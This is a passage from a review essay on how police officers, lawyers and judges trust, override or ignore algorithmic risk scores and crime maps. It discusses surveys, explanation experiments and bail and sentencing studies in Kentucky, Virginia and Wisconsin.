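Two ethnographies, for which researchers spent long periods watching people at work, help explain why officials resist these tools. Sarah Brayne studied Los Angeles police officers who used PredPol, and Angèle Christin studied prosecutors and judges who had a pretrial risk tool. Christin published her account in 2017 and Brayne published hers in 2020, so both describe practice in the 2010s. Brayne also examined LASER, a programme that targeted individuals. According to Marciniak, Los Angeles had stopped using it by 2022.

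According to Pruss's summary of the two researchers' findings, both police and legal professionals felt that the new technology could track their performance and narrow their discretion. They responded by dragging their feet, or by manipulating the data until the system was useless. Resistance was strongest where managers had also come to use a tool to monitor and control staff. Esthappan, citing Christin's work, describes a courtroom in the southern United States where judges in effect ignored the scores, which they saw as a form of oversight that devalued their skills.

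This explanation fits Police Scotland, where memories of numerical targets had turned people against data projects in general. It doesn't fit the Pennsylvania sentencing tool, which judges ignored even though it didn't monitor them. The English force is harder to judge. Its platform tracked officers' workloads and how much they used the software, so it should have provoked some resistance. Marciniak reports little, but he interviewed people who used the software heavily, which would have excluded officers who disliked the monitoring and rarely logged in.

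Observation can reveal foot-dragging that interviews may miss. Few officials will volunteer that they fill in a form badly on purpose, but a researcher who sits beside them for weeks may notice the delays and empty fields. The researcher may also notice that nobody reads a score. Pruss learned a good deal from what amounted to brief observations during her interviews, when a judge could not find the box on the form or reached for the phone.

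Observation can also show that discretion has moved. Brayne and Christin argue that predictive tools push it into less visible parts of an organisation, and Pruss found some support for this in pre-sentence reports. Judges told her that the probation officers who prepare these reports have enormous latitude. In one county, the officer recommends a sentence. A judge there might never look at the state's tool but still depend heavily on a risk assessment that a probation officer shaped.

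Observation also has limits. An observer in the public seats can't tell whether a judge looked at a risk score, because reading one takes only a second. Pretrial hearings are so fast and scripted that Esthappan considered observation inadequate without interviews.

Neither interviews nor observation can show how a score affected the outcome of a case. Judge Garcia detained the defendant with the extended magazine despite a low score, but observers could not tell whether scores had changed any of her six earlier decisions. In England, the safeguards for the threatened brother may have prevented a stabbing, or there might have been no stabbing even without them.

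Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts to measure the link between scores and decisions. Transcripts would cover far more hearings than one person can attend, but they contain only what judges said aloud. In the court he watched, judges routinely began by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions, even on days when they later rejected it.

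## Surveys and experiments with police officers, lawyers and judges

An experiment can show what a judge would have decided without a risk score, whereas a transcript records only what she said. A researcher can ask for a decision, show the advice and then let the person revise. The size of the revision measures behavioural trust in the advice. Focus groups and interviews mostly record stated trust, which is what people say about the advice.

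In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience of law enforcement or legal work, recruited by a survey company, between 14 October and 12 November 2022. About 42 percent were lawyers or law students, 31 percent were paralegals and 29 percent were from law enforcement, with some people counted in more than one group. Under 3 percent, or about 29 people, were judges.

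The researchers could not afford to limit the sample to people in criminal practice, so some respondents may have worked only in other areas of law, such as contracts.

### Forecasting reoffending with advice

The first of three experiments most closely resembles real risk scoring. Respondents read short profiles of defendants that gave their sex, age, current charge, number of earlier convictions and juvenile record. The eight profiles came from pretrial records in Broward County, Florida. The researchers excluded defendants with very low or very high COMPAS scores to avoid obvious cases. Respondents estimated the chance that the defendant would commit another felony within two years.

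Respondents then saw another estimate and could change their own. The researchers randomly varied its supposed source: a survey of 286 people like the respondent, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm based on thousands of past defendants' records. The estimate was the same whatever the source, which allowed the comparison needed to test for algorithm aversion.

The main measure was the weight of advice:

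weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |a − u₁|

Here u₁ is the respondent's first estimate, a is the advice and u₂ is the final estimate. Suppose a paralegal first estimates the risk at 40 percent, sees advice of 60 percent and settles on 45. She has moved 5 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

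Unlike an agreement rate, this measure does not count agreement that existed before the advice. If the paralegal's first estimate had been 60, the formula would divide by zero and give no result. Because the measure ignores the direction of the change, a paralegal who reacted against the advice and dropped to 35 would also get 0.25, unless the researchers removed such cases.

Of the respondents, 79 percent gave more weight to their own view than to the advice. The algorithm's advice got about 6 percent more weight than the judge's, which got about 12 percent more than the survey of peers. Both differences were statistically significant.

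The algorithm had only slightly more influence than the judge, though. If 6 percent means 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1, the paralegal in the example would move only 1.2 points further for the algorithm than for the judge. Kennedy and colleagues also measured how far final estimates were from the advice. The estimates were about one point closer when the advice came from the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is good evidence against algorithm aversion in this sample, but weaker evidence that anyone preferred the algorithm.

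Legal experience seemed to make little difference. In an earlier experiment with a national sample of the public, respondents also gave the algorithm about 6 percent more weight than the judge. Kennedy and colleagues found no significant differences between police, paralegals and lawyers. They had too few judges to test separately, so the experiment can't show whether judges respond the same way.

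There are two reasons to expect an algorithm to do well here. First, the description mentioned thousands of past records, which sounds like better evidence than one judge's career, so respondents may have been reacting to the amount of data rather than to the word "algorithm". Second, the profiles contained only facts that a tool can record, so respondents had no information that the algorithm lacked. A real official may know, for example, that the defendant's sister will drive them to court, and so have a reason to give the score less weight.

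### A warrant and a drug sentence

In the second experiment, respondents imagined they were a judge deciding whether to issue a warrant for police to search a robbery suspect's home. The identification came from an anonymous informant who had seen footage on television, an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots, or a facial recognition program. The researchers described each source as "75% (probable) sure". Respondents rated how likely they were to issue the warrant on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

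About 48 percent of respondents were likely to issue the warrant and 42 percent were unlikely to. Facial recognition and the eyewitness each raised support by about 5 percent compared with the informant, and did not differ significantly from each other. If that 5 percent means 0.05 on the converted scale, it equals a fifth of one step on the original five-point scale. Kennedy and colleagues write in their introduction that respondents relied on the algorithm more than on eyewitnesses, but their results don't support this.

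In the third experiment, respondents chose a sentence of between 1 and 20 years for a defendant with no record who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser rated him low risk and recommended two years. The adviser was a probation officer, the prosecutors, an experienced judge or an algorithm that judges and computer scientists had developed.

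This time, respondents chose sentences significantly further from the recommendation when it came from the algorithm or the judge than when it came from a probation officer or prosecutors. The difference was about the same for the algorithm and the judge.

| Decision | Sources compared | Measure | Where the algorithm came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another felony | Survey of peers, judge, algorithm | Weight of advice; distance from advice | First by weight; level with the judge by distance |
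| Warrant to search a home | Informant, eyewitness, facial recognition | Likelihood of issuing it | Above the informant, level with the eyewitness |
| Prison sentence | Probation officer, prosecutors, judge, algorithm | Distance from advice | Level with the judge, behind the other two |

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people who accept an algorithm's forecasts may not accept its judgement about what someone deserves, or that they distrust a use of algorithms they haven't met before. Either could be true, but neither explains why a second judge's advice did just as badly. They also suggest that people are persuaded by advice that goes against the adviser's usual interest. This fits the prosecutors better than the probation officer, since a prosecutor who asks for two years when the guidelines start at five presumably has a good reason. Perhaps respondents expected sentencing advice from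 probation officers and prosecutors, who often give it, and found it odd from a second judge.

### What respondents said about algorithms

After the first experiment, the researchers asked respondents why they had or hadn't trusted the advice. Many who had seen the algorithm's estimate were doubtful. One wrote, "What data base? How did they create it?" Officials in focus groups had asked similar questions. Other respondents thought no formula could predict irrational behaviour.

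Some respondents' use of the algorithm did not match their written opinions. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another wrote "Algorithms are good" but gave the algorithm's estimates no weight. Respondents who trusted the algorithm usually did so because they thought it was accurate.

It is unclear how common such mismatches were, because Kennedy and colleagues illustrate them with selected respondents and do not report a correlation between what people wrote and how far they moved. They also used software to classify comments as positive or negative, and found that respondents were slightly *more* positive about the algorithm's advice than about the judge's or the survey's. On this evidence, people's words were consistent with their behaviour when they commented on a particular piece of advice.

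Respondents expressed distrust more clearly at the end, when the researchers asked everyone to comment on the growing use of algorithms to advise on bail and sentencing. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones. One respondent thought algorithms should not "replace our human intuition or empathy".

Kennedy and colleagues are right that distrust did not stop people from using the advice, but that isn't necessarily inconsistent. A lawyer can object to courts using algorithms in general and still find a particular estimate informative. A sceptic can also give advice some weight. A paralegal who moves from 40 to 45 after seeing an estimate of 60 is behaving like a sceptic, because she

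gives the estimate only a quarter of the weight. Most respondents gave every source, human or not, less than half the weight.

The best-known measure of judges' stated views is a one-question poll by the National Judicial College, which trains judges in Nevada. Kennedy and colleagues cite it as a survey of 369 judges, 65 percent of whom thought AI a "useful" tool for dealing with bias, but they probably misreport the result. *Content Analysis of Judges’ Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools* (Fine, Le and Miller, 2023) analyses what appears to be the same poll and gives its wording. In January 2020 the college asked whether AI "holds promise to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions", and 243 of 381 judges (64 percent) answered no. The headline of the college article that Kennedy and colleagues cite also states that judges "remain skeptical".

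In the poll, 168 judges added comments, which Fine and colleagues split into 325 statements. They classed 229 as negative, 63 as positive and 33 as neutral. The most common concerns were that only people can understand some important aspects of a case (84 statements), that the data or programming might be flawed (73) and that judges need their discretion (61). Judges expressed a fear of being replaced in 30 statements, but in 48 they mentioned some way the tools could be useful.

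Fine and colleagues call the judges' negative views algorithm aversion, but that goes too far because the college's poll didn't ask them to compare an algorithm with a human adviser or say whether they would use a risk score. A judge might doubt that software can remove bias and still want to know a defendant's risk. The judges had all had some contact with the college and chose to reply, and the poll didn't record whether they had ever seen a risk score. *Judging AI*, a later survey of 317 judges recruited through the college, covers more topics, including trust and willingness to adopt AI, but it still records only what judges say they would do, not what they do.

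Recent figures on judges' use of AI are even less informative about risk scores, because judges may not think of a risk score as AI. More than 60 percent of the federal judges who answered a 2026 survey had used at least one AI tool in their work, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Fewer than 5 percent used AI to inform or make decisions, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. When Kennedy and colleagues interviewed legal professionals before their own survey, most did not seem to recognise common tools as algorithms.

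### Judges who saw how a score would change

Many officials who distrust a score say they want to know how it works, and explaining it might lead them to use it more, or use it better. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* tested this with eight sitting state judges, who had spent an average of 16 years on the bench and all came from districts that use the PSA.

Each judge spent about an hour on Zoom deciding invented bail cases, based on real ones from Iowa, while thinking aloud. After a first decision using the usual PSA report, the judge saw a *counterfactual explanation*, which shows how small a change in the facts would have changed the tool's output. If the tool's formula f turns a defendant's facts x into a recommendation y, the explanation is

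the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = y′

where y′ is some other recommendation. The PSA has only nine factors, so the researchers could check every possible combination and keep those that differed from the real defendant in a single respect. A judge might learn, for example, that a man with two missed court dates would have had a milder recommendation with only one.

This could be useful. Suppose a recommendation would change if the defendant were 23 instead of 22. A judge who thinks a year of age shouldn't matter so much could adjust for it, or decide that a tool this sensitive deserves less trust.

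At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. "I see that he's only got one failure to appear," one remarked about a defendant who had two. When an explanation included an extra pending charge, the same judge wanted to know what the charge was. Judges were especially puzzled when they saw one set of changes that would make the recommendation stricter and another that would make it more lenient, since both could not be true of the same defendant.

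Once the judges understood, they ignored the explanations. The study takes its title from one judge's objection, and another judge was "more firmly convinced" of having been right.

Poor instructions can't be the whole reason. After the first four judges all misread the explanations, the researchers gave the other four a live presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain the idea correctly, but during the cases they still confused the hypothetical facts with real ones and kept their decisions.

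The researchers attribute this to legal training. Judges often consider what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, such as whether a victim would still have been injured, but they don't normally ask what would happen if the defendant had a different past. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a guess the researchers made after seeing the results.

The judges may also have had little use for knowing how easily a score might change, because several cared more about the charge and the individual risk factors than about the score. One judge did see a use for it, and would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask someone to explain if a single change moved the recommendation several levels. The same judge could imagine using an explanation to set aside an old missed court date if the lawyers had shown that the defendant had since turned their life around.

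The misreading is more worrying than the indifference. A judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail somebody because of an explanation meant to make the decision fairer.

Thinking aloud also showed that the judges used the ordinary PSA report in different ways, which would not be obvious from an agreement rate. One claimed to rely mostly on the facts of the case, but also described accepting the recommendation when the score was a one or a six and checking the individual factors only for scores in the middle. Another put the risk factors first but, for consistency, would "tend to default" to the recommendation when it wasn't far from their own view. A third never looked at the recommendations.

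A fourth judge had attended training where officials asked judges to follow the PSA's recommendations during an assessment of how well the tool worked. This judge often followed them even when they seemed demanding for the defendant. The judge evidently did not feel free to ignore the recommendations, although policymakers and Arnold Ventures, which developed the PSA, present them as optional.

Not everyone who used the scores regularly understood them. One judge objected that a young man with a single charge and no record had scored 2 for "new criminal activity", apparently mistaking this for a count of his current charges. The score was a forecast of a new arrest, which is more likely for young defendants. A sentence explaining this might have helped the judge more than any counterfactual.

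### Explaining predictions to Dutch police officers

In the experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Friso Selten and two colleagues separately varied whether a recommendation matched Dutch officers' intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers followed recommendations that matched their intuition, and explanations made no difference. ALGOPOL, the research project behind the experiment, adds in *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023) that officers still followed their intuition when the system prompted them to do otherwise.

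*‘Just like I thought’* points out that when officers disagree with the system, those who stick to their own view can catch its mistakes, though they also keep their own biases.

This is compatible with Kennedy and colleagues' finding that respondents moved towards advice that differed from their own view, because people can change an estimate without changing their decision. Suppose an officer would act only if he put a risk above 50 percent, and gives a score a weight of 0.3. If he starts at 40 percent and the score is 60, he ends at 46 and still doesn't act. If he starts at 47, he ends at about 51 and acts. A score can therefore influence everyone who sees it but alter few decisions, mostly those that were already close.

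Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested whether explanations make officers trust an algorithmic system more. The participants were 12 retired Dutch officers, most of whom had held senior posts. Serving officers had been reluctant to take part because of the debate over the EU's AI Act.

The officers had to choose where to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, they read investigation notes and picked a spot on a map, then saw the AI's choice and made a final decision, all within three minutes. Some officers saw no explanation of the AI's choice, and the others saw one in text, pictures or both. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten.

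Officers who saw explanations with both text and pictures rated their trust at about 61 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with about 41 for the other officers, but they did not make better decisions. A couple of naturally trusting officers could have produced the whole difference in trust, because the 12 officers were split across four conditions, with about three in each. Among 180 members of the public who did the same task, the type of explanation had no significant effect on trust.

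The task gave explanations little chance to improve decisions. The researchers decided in advance which answers were correct, and the AI was right in four of the eight rounds. It supposedly had good data about the area in four rounds, but it was right in only two of those, the same number as in the other four. Learning from an explanation that the AI had good data therefore didn't help an officer tell when to follow it.

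The investigation notes were a better guide than the AI, pointing to the correct answer in five rounds. The officers averaged about four correct answers, the same as if they had followed the AI every time. Half of them wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's advice. As in Selten's experiment, some valued the advice when it matched their own thinking. For others, no explanation could have helped. One thought it "fundamentally wrong" to use AI for predictive policing.

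Members of the public who receive algorithmic recommendations seem easier to reassure. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which explaining a recommendation raised trust among citizens using digital police services, whatever form the explanation took. They suggest that people may appreciate the effort of explaining. If so, this is a reason for caution, since an explanation would raise trust in a bad tool as much as in a good one.

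### The first map on the screen

For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people in Milwaukee to work with a map showing where crimes such as robbery and car theft were concentrated. The sessions took place between May and August 2019. Thirty-nine participants were ordinary residents, 14 had a background in software or data science, and seven worked for police departments and had used crime maps before.

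The software draws a small hill over each recorded crime and adds the hills together, so that places with many crimes appear as peaks. Users could change several settings, including the width of the hills, which affects how many hotspots appear. Two clusters of burglaries a few streets apart show up as separate hotspots when the hills are narrow but merge into one when they are wide.

The residents and technical participants experimented with the settings, but to the researchers' surprise, none of the officers did. The officers studied the first map at length and related it to streets they knew. When the researchers encouraged one officer to try another map, he declined, saying that such algorithms usually give "some satisfactory outcomes".

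Haque and colleagues call this anchoring, but the officers may have had sensible reasons for keeping the default settings. Someone with no reason to prefer wide hills to narrow ones might as well keep the default, and experienced users may expect it to be adequate. The officers also asked for changes that the settings could not make, such as adding police district borders or showing how different crimes were related. They didn't defer to the map in everything. When asked to place five patrol cars, they put them close together so that officers could back each other up, while the other participants spread them out.

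Accepting the first map didn't mean the officers trusted the technology in general, either. One officer complained that nobody had ever told his team how their own department's predictions worked, and that these sometimes contradicted what they knew of the neighbourhood. In the experiment, the officers seem to have used the map mainly to confirm what they already believed. The researchers in Milwaukee described this as relying too heavily on the software, although it is close to what the Dutch officers did.

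Haque and colleagues also report that officers overestimated the number of hotspots by more than the other groups did, but their appendix shows a larger overestimate for technical participants. Averaged over the three maps, the highest estimates exceeded the true number by about 21 among technical participants, 18 among officers and 14 among residents. With only seven officers, even a consistent difference would mean little. A crime map is also a weaker test than a risk score, because it makes no recommendation about a particular person.

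### What an invented case leaves out

None of these experiments could give officials much reason to fear blame, because releasing an imaginary defendant would not bring public criticism. If officials follow high scores partly to protect themselves, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests, these experiments will underestimate how much those scores influence them. Mehrotra and colleagues came closest to simulating accountability by telling participants that a fictional intelligence chief would review their choices, but participants risked losing only ten points, a much milder consequence than facing an inquiry.

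The experiments may also exaggerate the influence of scores because participants had to look at the advice. Kennedy and colleagues' survey displayed it next to the respondent's own first estimate and invited them to update that estimate. The Pennsylvania judges who couldn't find the box on their form had no such prompt. Some respondents may also have changed their estimates by a few points because they felt they were expected to, although this should have increased the influence of the judge's advice as much as the algorithm's.

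Kennedy and colleagues didn't compare the quality of respondents' estimates before and after the advice, so a weight of 0.25 might mean that respondents relied too much on a bad forecast or too little on a good one. The sentencing case had a single recommendation, for leniency, so it can't show whether respondents would have followed an algorithm as readily if it had recommended a harsher sentence. Researchers could deal with some of these problems by showing officials advice that is sometimes clearly wrong.

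In Kennedy and colleagues' forecasting experiment and Mehrotra and colleagues' patrol task, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. This makes the advice's influence easy to measure but may also reduce it, since people don't like to abandon an answer they have just given. A New Jersey police officer seeking a warrant, however, sees the preliminary score before choosing how to submit the complaint, and may never form a separate estimate.

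## Court records and field trials of scores given to judges

Courts don't ask judges for their own estimate of risk before showing them the score. To measure the score's effect on a decision, researchers therefore need similar cases in which the judge had no score, or had the same score without a recommendation. They commonly find such cases in three ways, each of which depends on an assumption that could be false.

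### Finding cases to compare

Researchers can compare decisions before and after a court adopts a tool. Suppose judges released 50 percent of defendants without money bail in the year before and 60 percent in the year after. The tool caused the extra 10 points only if no other change, such as jail crowding or a new policy on whom police arrest, would have affected the rate. If release also rose by 4 points among defendants the tool didn't cover, a careful researcher would subtract those 4 points and attribute the other 6 to the tool. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes the two groups' release rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

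Another approach compares defendants just above and just below the cut-off between two risk bands. A defendant with 13 points may count as moderate risk and one with 14 as high risk, although they are nearly identical. If judges treat them very differently, the band is probably the reason. This assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off, and that officers don't deliberately move people across it, as some in Colorado may have done when they overruled defendants' answers about alcohol. The result applies only to people near the cut-off.

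Random assignment needs the fewest assumptions. If a court shows judges the score in a random half of cases, the two halves otherwise differ only by chance. But the scores may still affect decisions in the other half. A judge who sees hundreds of scores might learn to pay more attention to missed court dates, even for defendants without a score, and the trial would then miss part of the tool's effect.

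### Kentucky's reform and its fading effect

In June 2011 a Kentucky law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider a computed risk level when setting bail and recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was the first study of the change.

In the months after assessments became mandatory in Kentucky, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). But the change didn't last, and The Intercept quotes Stevenson saying that judges went back to their earlier ways. Kentucky is apparently not unusual. Riley (2024) writes that pretrial tools often have a negligible effect on the number of people in jail, and that any reduction shrinks over time, sometimes within months.

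According to a brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organisation, the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Bail decisions could still have changed a lot at first. The change may have faded, for example, or judges may have dropped money bail mainly for defendants who could afford it. That would not reduce the jail population, because those defendants would have paid and been released anyway.

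A different Kentucky programme took the decision away from judges by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. These were easy cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Kentucky's jails could have held fewer people if judges had been more willing to release defendants.

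House Bill 463 also shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Another of its provisions required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. With fewer minor cases reaching judges, the remaining cases would be more serious on average, and judges might well release a smaller share of defendants even if they followed every recommendation. A simple comparison would then understate the effect of the recommendations. If police adopted citations gradually, the effect could even appear to fade.

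### From raw rates to the effect of a recommendation

Albright's study of algorithmic recommendations avoids this problem by leaving out the offences for which police were now supposed to issue citations. It covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, when Kentucky's method of calculating risk did not change.

A pretrial officer interviewed each defendant, added up points from a checklist and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The judge decided within a few minutes. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers gave judges only the risk level, and before the reform they could choose whether to mention it. Afterwards they had to mention it, and the recommendation for defendants with fewer than 14 points was release without money bail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as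 "flight risk".

The calculation starts with how much more often judges released people without money bail when their scores were just below each cut-off than when they were just above it. All figures are in percentage points.

| Cut-off | What changes there | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high (13 to 14 points) | Risk level, criminal history and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
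| Low/moderate (5 to 6 points) | Risk level only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Only part of the 12.7-point gap can be attributed to the recommendation. People just above the upper cut-off also have a worse risk level, and about 60 percent of them have a previous felony conviction, compared with 40 percent just below it. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting this leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

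Even this figure may be slightly too high, because some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law. If they all had, the old gap would have been larger than 6.5 points. Albright uses the lower cut-off to estimate how often judges heard the level. At that cut-off the risk level changes but the recommendation does not, so the gap should have been the same before and after the law if judges always knew the level. It was 7.9 points before and 9.9 after, so judges seem to have used the level in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

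The effect of the recommendation, R, is then:

R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

where L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". L can't be negative if a higher risk level only makes judges stricter. It also can't be more than 6.5/0.80, or about 8.1 points, because even if the risk level explained the whole of the old gap, judges used it only 80 percent of the time. So R is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges released only 16 percent of defendants with 14 points without money bail, which makes this an increase of about 30 to 40 percent. Out of 100 defendants near the cut-off, the recommendation spared about five or six from money bail.

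The range of 4.6 to 6.2 reflects only uncertainty about how many judges knew the risk level. It doesn't account for chance variation, which is considerable because the data from before the law cover less than three months.

Among all low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 points from about 31 percent, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. The law therefore changed about one decision in seven, though this estimate includes any effect of judges hearing the risk level for the first time. Judges still required money bail in more than half of the cases where the state had recommended against it.

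The state had asked judges to make a large change. About 90 percent of defendants were rated low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of all defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14 to match judges' existing practice.

### Why the recommendation changed decisions

If recommendations affected judges' decisions only by informing them about risk, they should have made no difference when judges already knew the risk. Albright tests this with people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7 percent of cases. Judges hardly needed a tool to see that these people were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose, by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent.

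Albright concludes that the results are consistent with recommendations making mistakes less costly for judges, as the fear-of-blame explanation predicts.

The study is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but weaker evidence that they feared blame. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for overriding it. Court records would look the same whether judges had these motives or feared blame. A court could separate the motives by not requiring a reason in some cases, or by showing some recommendations only to the judge.

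In their election study, Angelova and colleagues found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. This is better evidence on whether fear of blame influences judges, because an election doesn't change what they know about defendants.

Other records suggest that officials also follow recommendations outside bail hearings. Albright cites David Hausman (2024), who found that US immigration officials released half as many people after their agency removed release recommendations from its software. The agency changed the software's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

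Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) found more revealing evidence in cases where someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Errors in either direction affected the sentence the judge imposed. An arithmetic error doesn't justify a longer sentence, so this is a clear case of over-reliance by sitting judges, although they were relying on guidelines rather than risk scores.

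### Virginia, and overrides that differ by race

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overrode its recommendations and that its influence declined over time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated that if judges had always complied, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted.

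Age, marital status and employment all predicted judges' departures from the tool's advice, generally towards leniency. Race also predicted departures, but towards longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges may be biased against people from other groups. This is plausible, though the judges may also have known things about these cases that the researchers' data left out.

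The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's pretrial tool increased racial disparities in release. Riley says such tools may increase discrimination, perhaps because judges more often override them in favour of white defendants and against Black and Latino ones.

This could happen even if the tool treats everyone alike, as an invented example shows. Suppose judges release 30 percent of moderate-risk white defendants and 28 percent of moderate-risk Black defendants without money bail. The tool then starts recommending such release for both groups, but judges override it more often for Black defendants, so the rates rise to 50 and 38 percent. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 2 percentage points to 12.

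The same figures could arise without any judge treating similar defendants differently. If most Black defendants live in cities where judges ignore the tool, and most white defendants live in counties where judges follow it, the statewide gap will also grow. Only a comparison of similar defendants who appear before the same judges can distinguish between the two explanations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review of 21 articles by Lawson and colleagues that found little evidence that risk tools had unequal effects by race or ethnicity, but found few high-quality studies.

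### What a detained person would have done

When a tool recommends release and the judge detains the defendant anyway, nobody can find out whether the override prevented a crime or was a mistake. The defendant was in jail, so he had no chance to attack someone or to go home and turn up in court. Researchers call this lack of outcomes for people whom judges chose not to release the selective labels problem.

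Court records therefore show what happened after a judge released someone against a recommendation to detain, but when she detained someone against a recommendation to release, they don't show what would have happened if she had followed it. If a judge detained 50 people against the tool's advice, her records would look the same whether she was right every time or wrong every time.

Some researchers assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, as Stevenson and Doleac did in their simulation. This amounts to assuming that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is what the study was supposed to find out. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and the judge releases 80, of whom 16 reoffend, and detains 20. If the detained defendants would have reoffended at the same rate, 4 of them would have done so, and the judge locked up 16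 people needlessly. But she may have detained those 20 because each had threatened a witness, which the tool did not record, and 12 of them might have reoffended if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this in the bail study whose model of judges' habits outperformed the judges. Courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. In a simplified example, a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 10 of them misbehave. A lenient judge with a similar group releases 90, and 19 misbehave. About 9 of the extra 20 people released, or 45 percent, therefore misbehave. That rate is a fair estimate for the people the strict judge jailed but the lenient one would have released.

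This method fails for the remaining 10 people, whom even the lenient judge jails. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about such people and estimated that an algorithm deciding alone could either cut misconduct by up to 24.7 percent or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people.

Virginia's sentencing decisions are even harder to evaluate than bail decisions. The law often allows judges to consider only risk when they decide bail, but a judge may deliberately give a low-risk offender a long sentence as punishment.

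### Which judges improve on the tool

Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges under such a law and adapted the comparison between judges to test overrides of an algorithm. They report in a 2022 draft that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining 100 people, half of whom would misbehave if released. A judge overrides it and releases 20 of them. If 10 of the 20 misbehave, she did no better than if she had picked them at random. If only 4 do, she evidently noticed something the tool didn't account for.

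Some judges outperformed the tool, apparently because they consistently used information in the case reports. The researchers collected details that the tool lacked, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, and used them to train a model to predict each judge's decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the extra details improved the model's predictions for the judges who outperformed the tool but worsened them for those who didn't. The better judges were also less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult.

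Only about six judges outperformed the tool, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere. But a county that wants to keep good overrides would do better to learn what such judges look at than to discourage all overrides.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. His estimate is a minimum and rests on weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve, so it is compatible with the figure of 90 percent. He also found that letting an algorithm take over only the decisions where judges make systematic mistakes would clearly improve results. The benefit of letting it take over every decision depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

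### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether judges saw the PSA at a defendant's first hearing, over 30 months between 2017 and 2019 (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and clerks calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, the judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history; otherwise, the judge got none of this.

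*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the choice between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases defendants on a promise to return. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen, so defendants given cash bail have to deposit the money with the court to get out.

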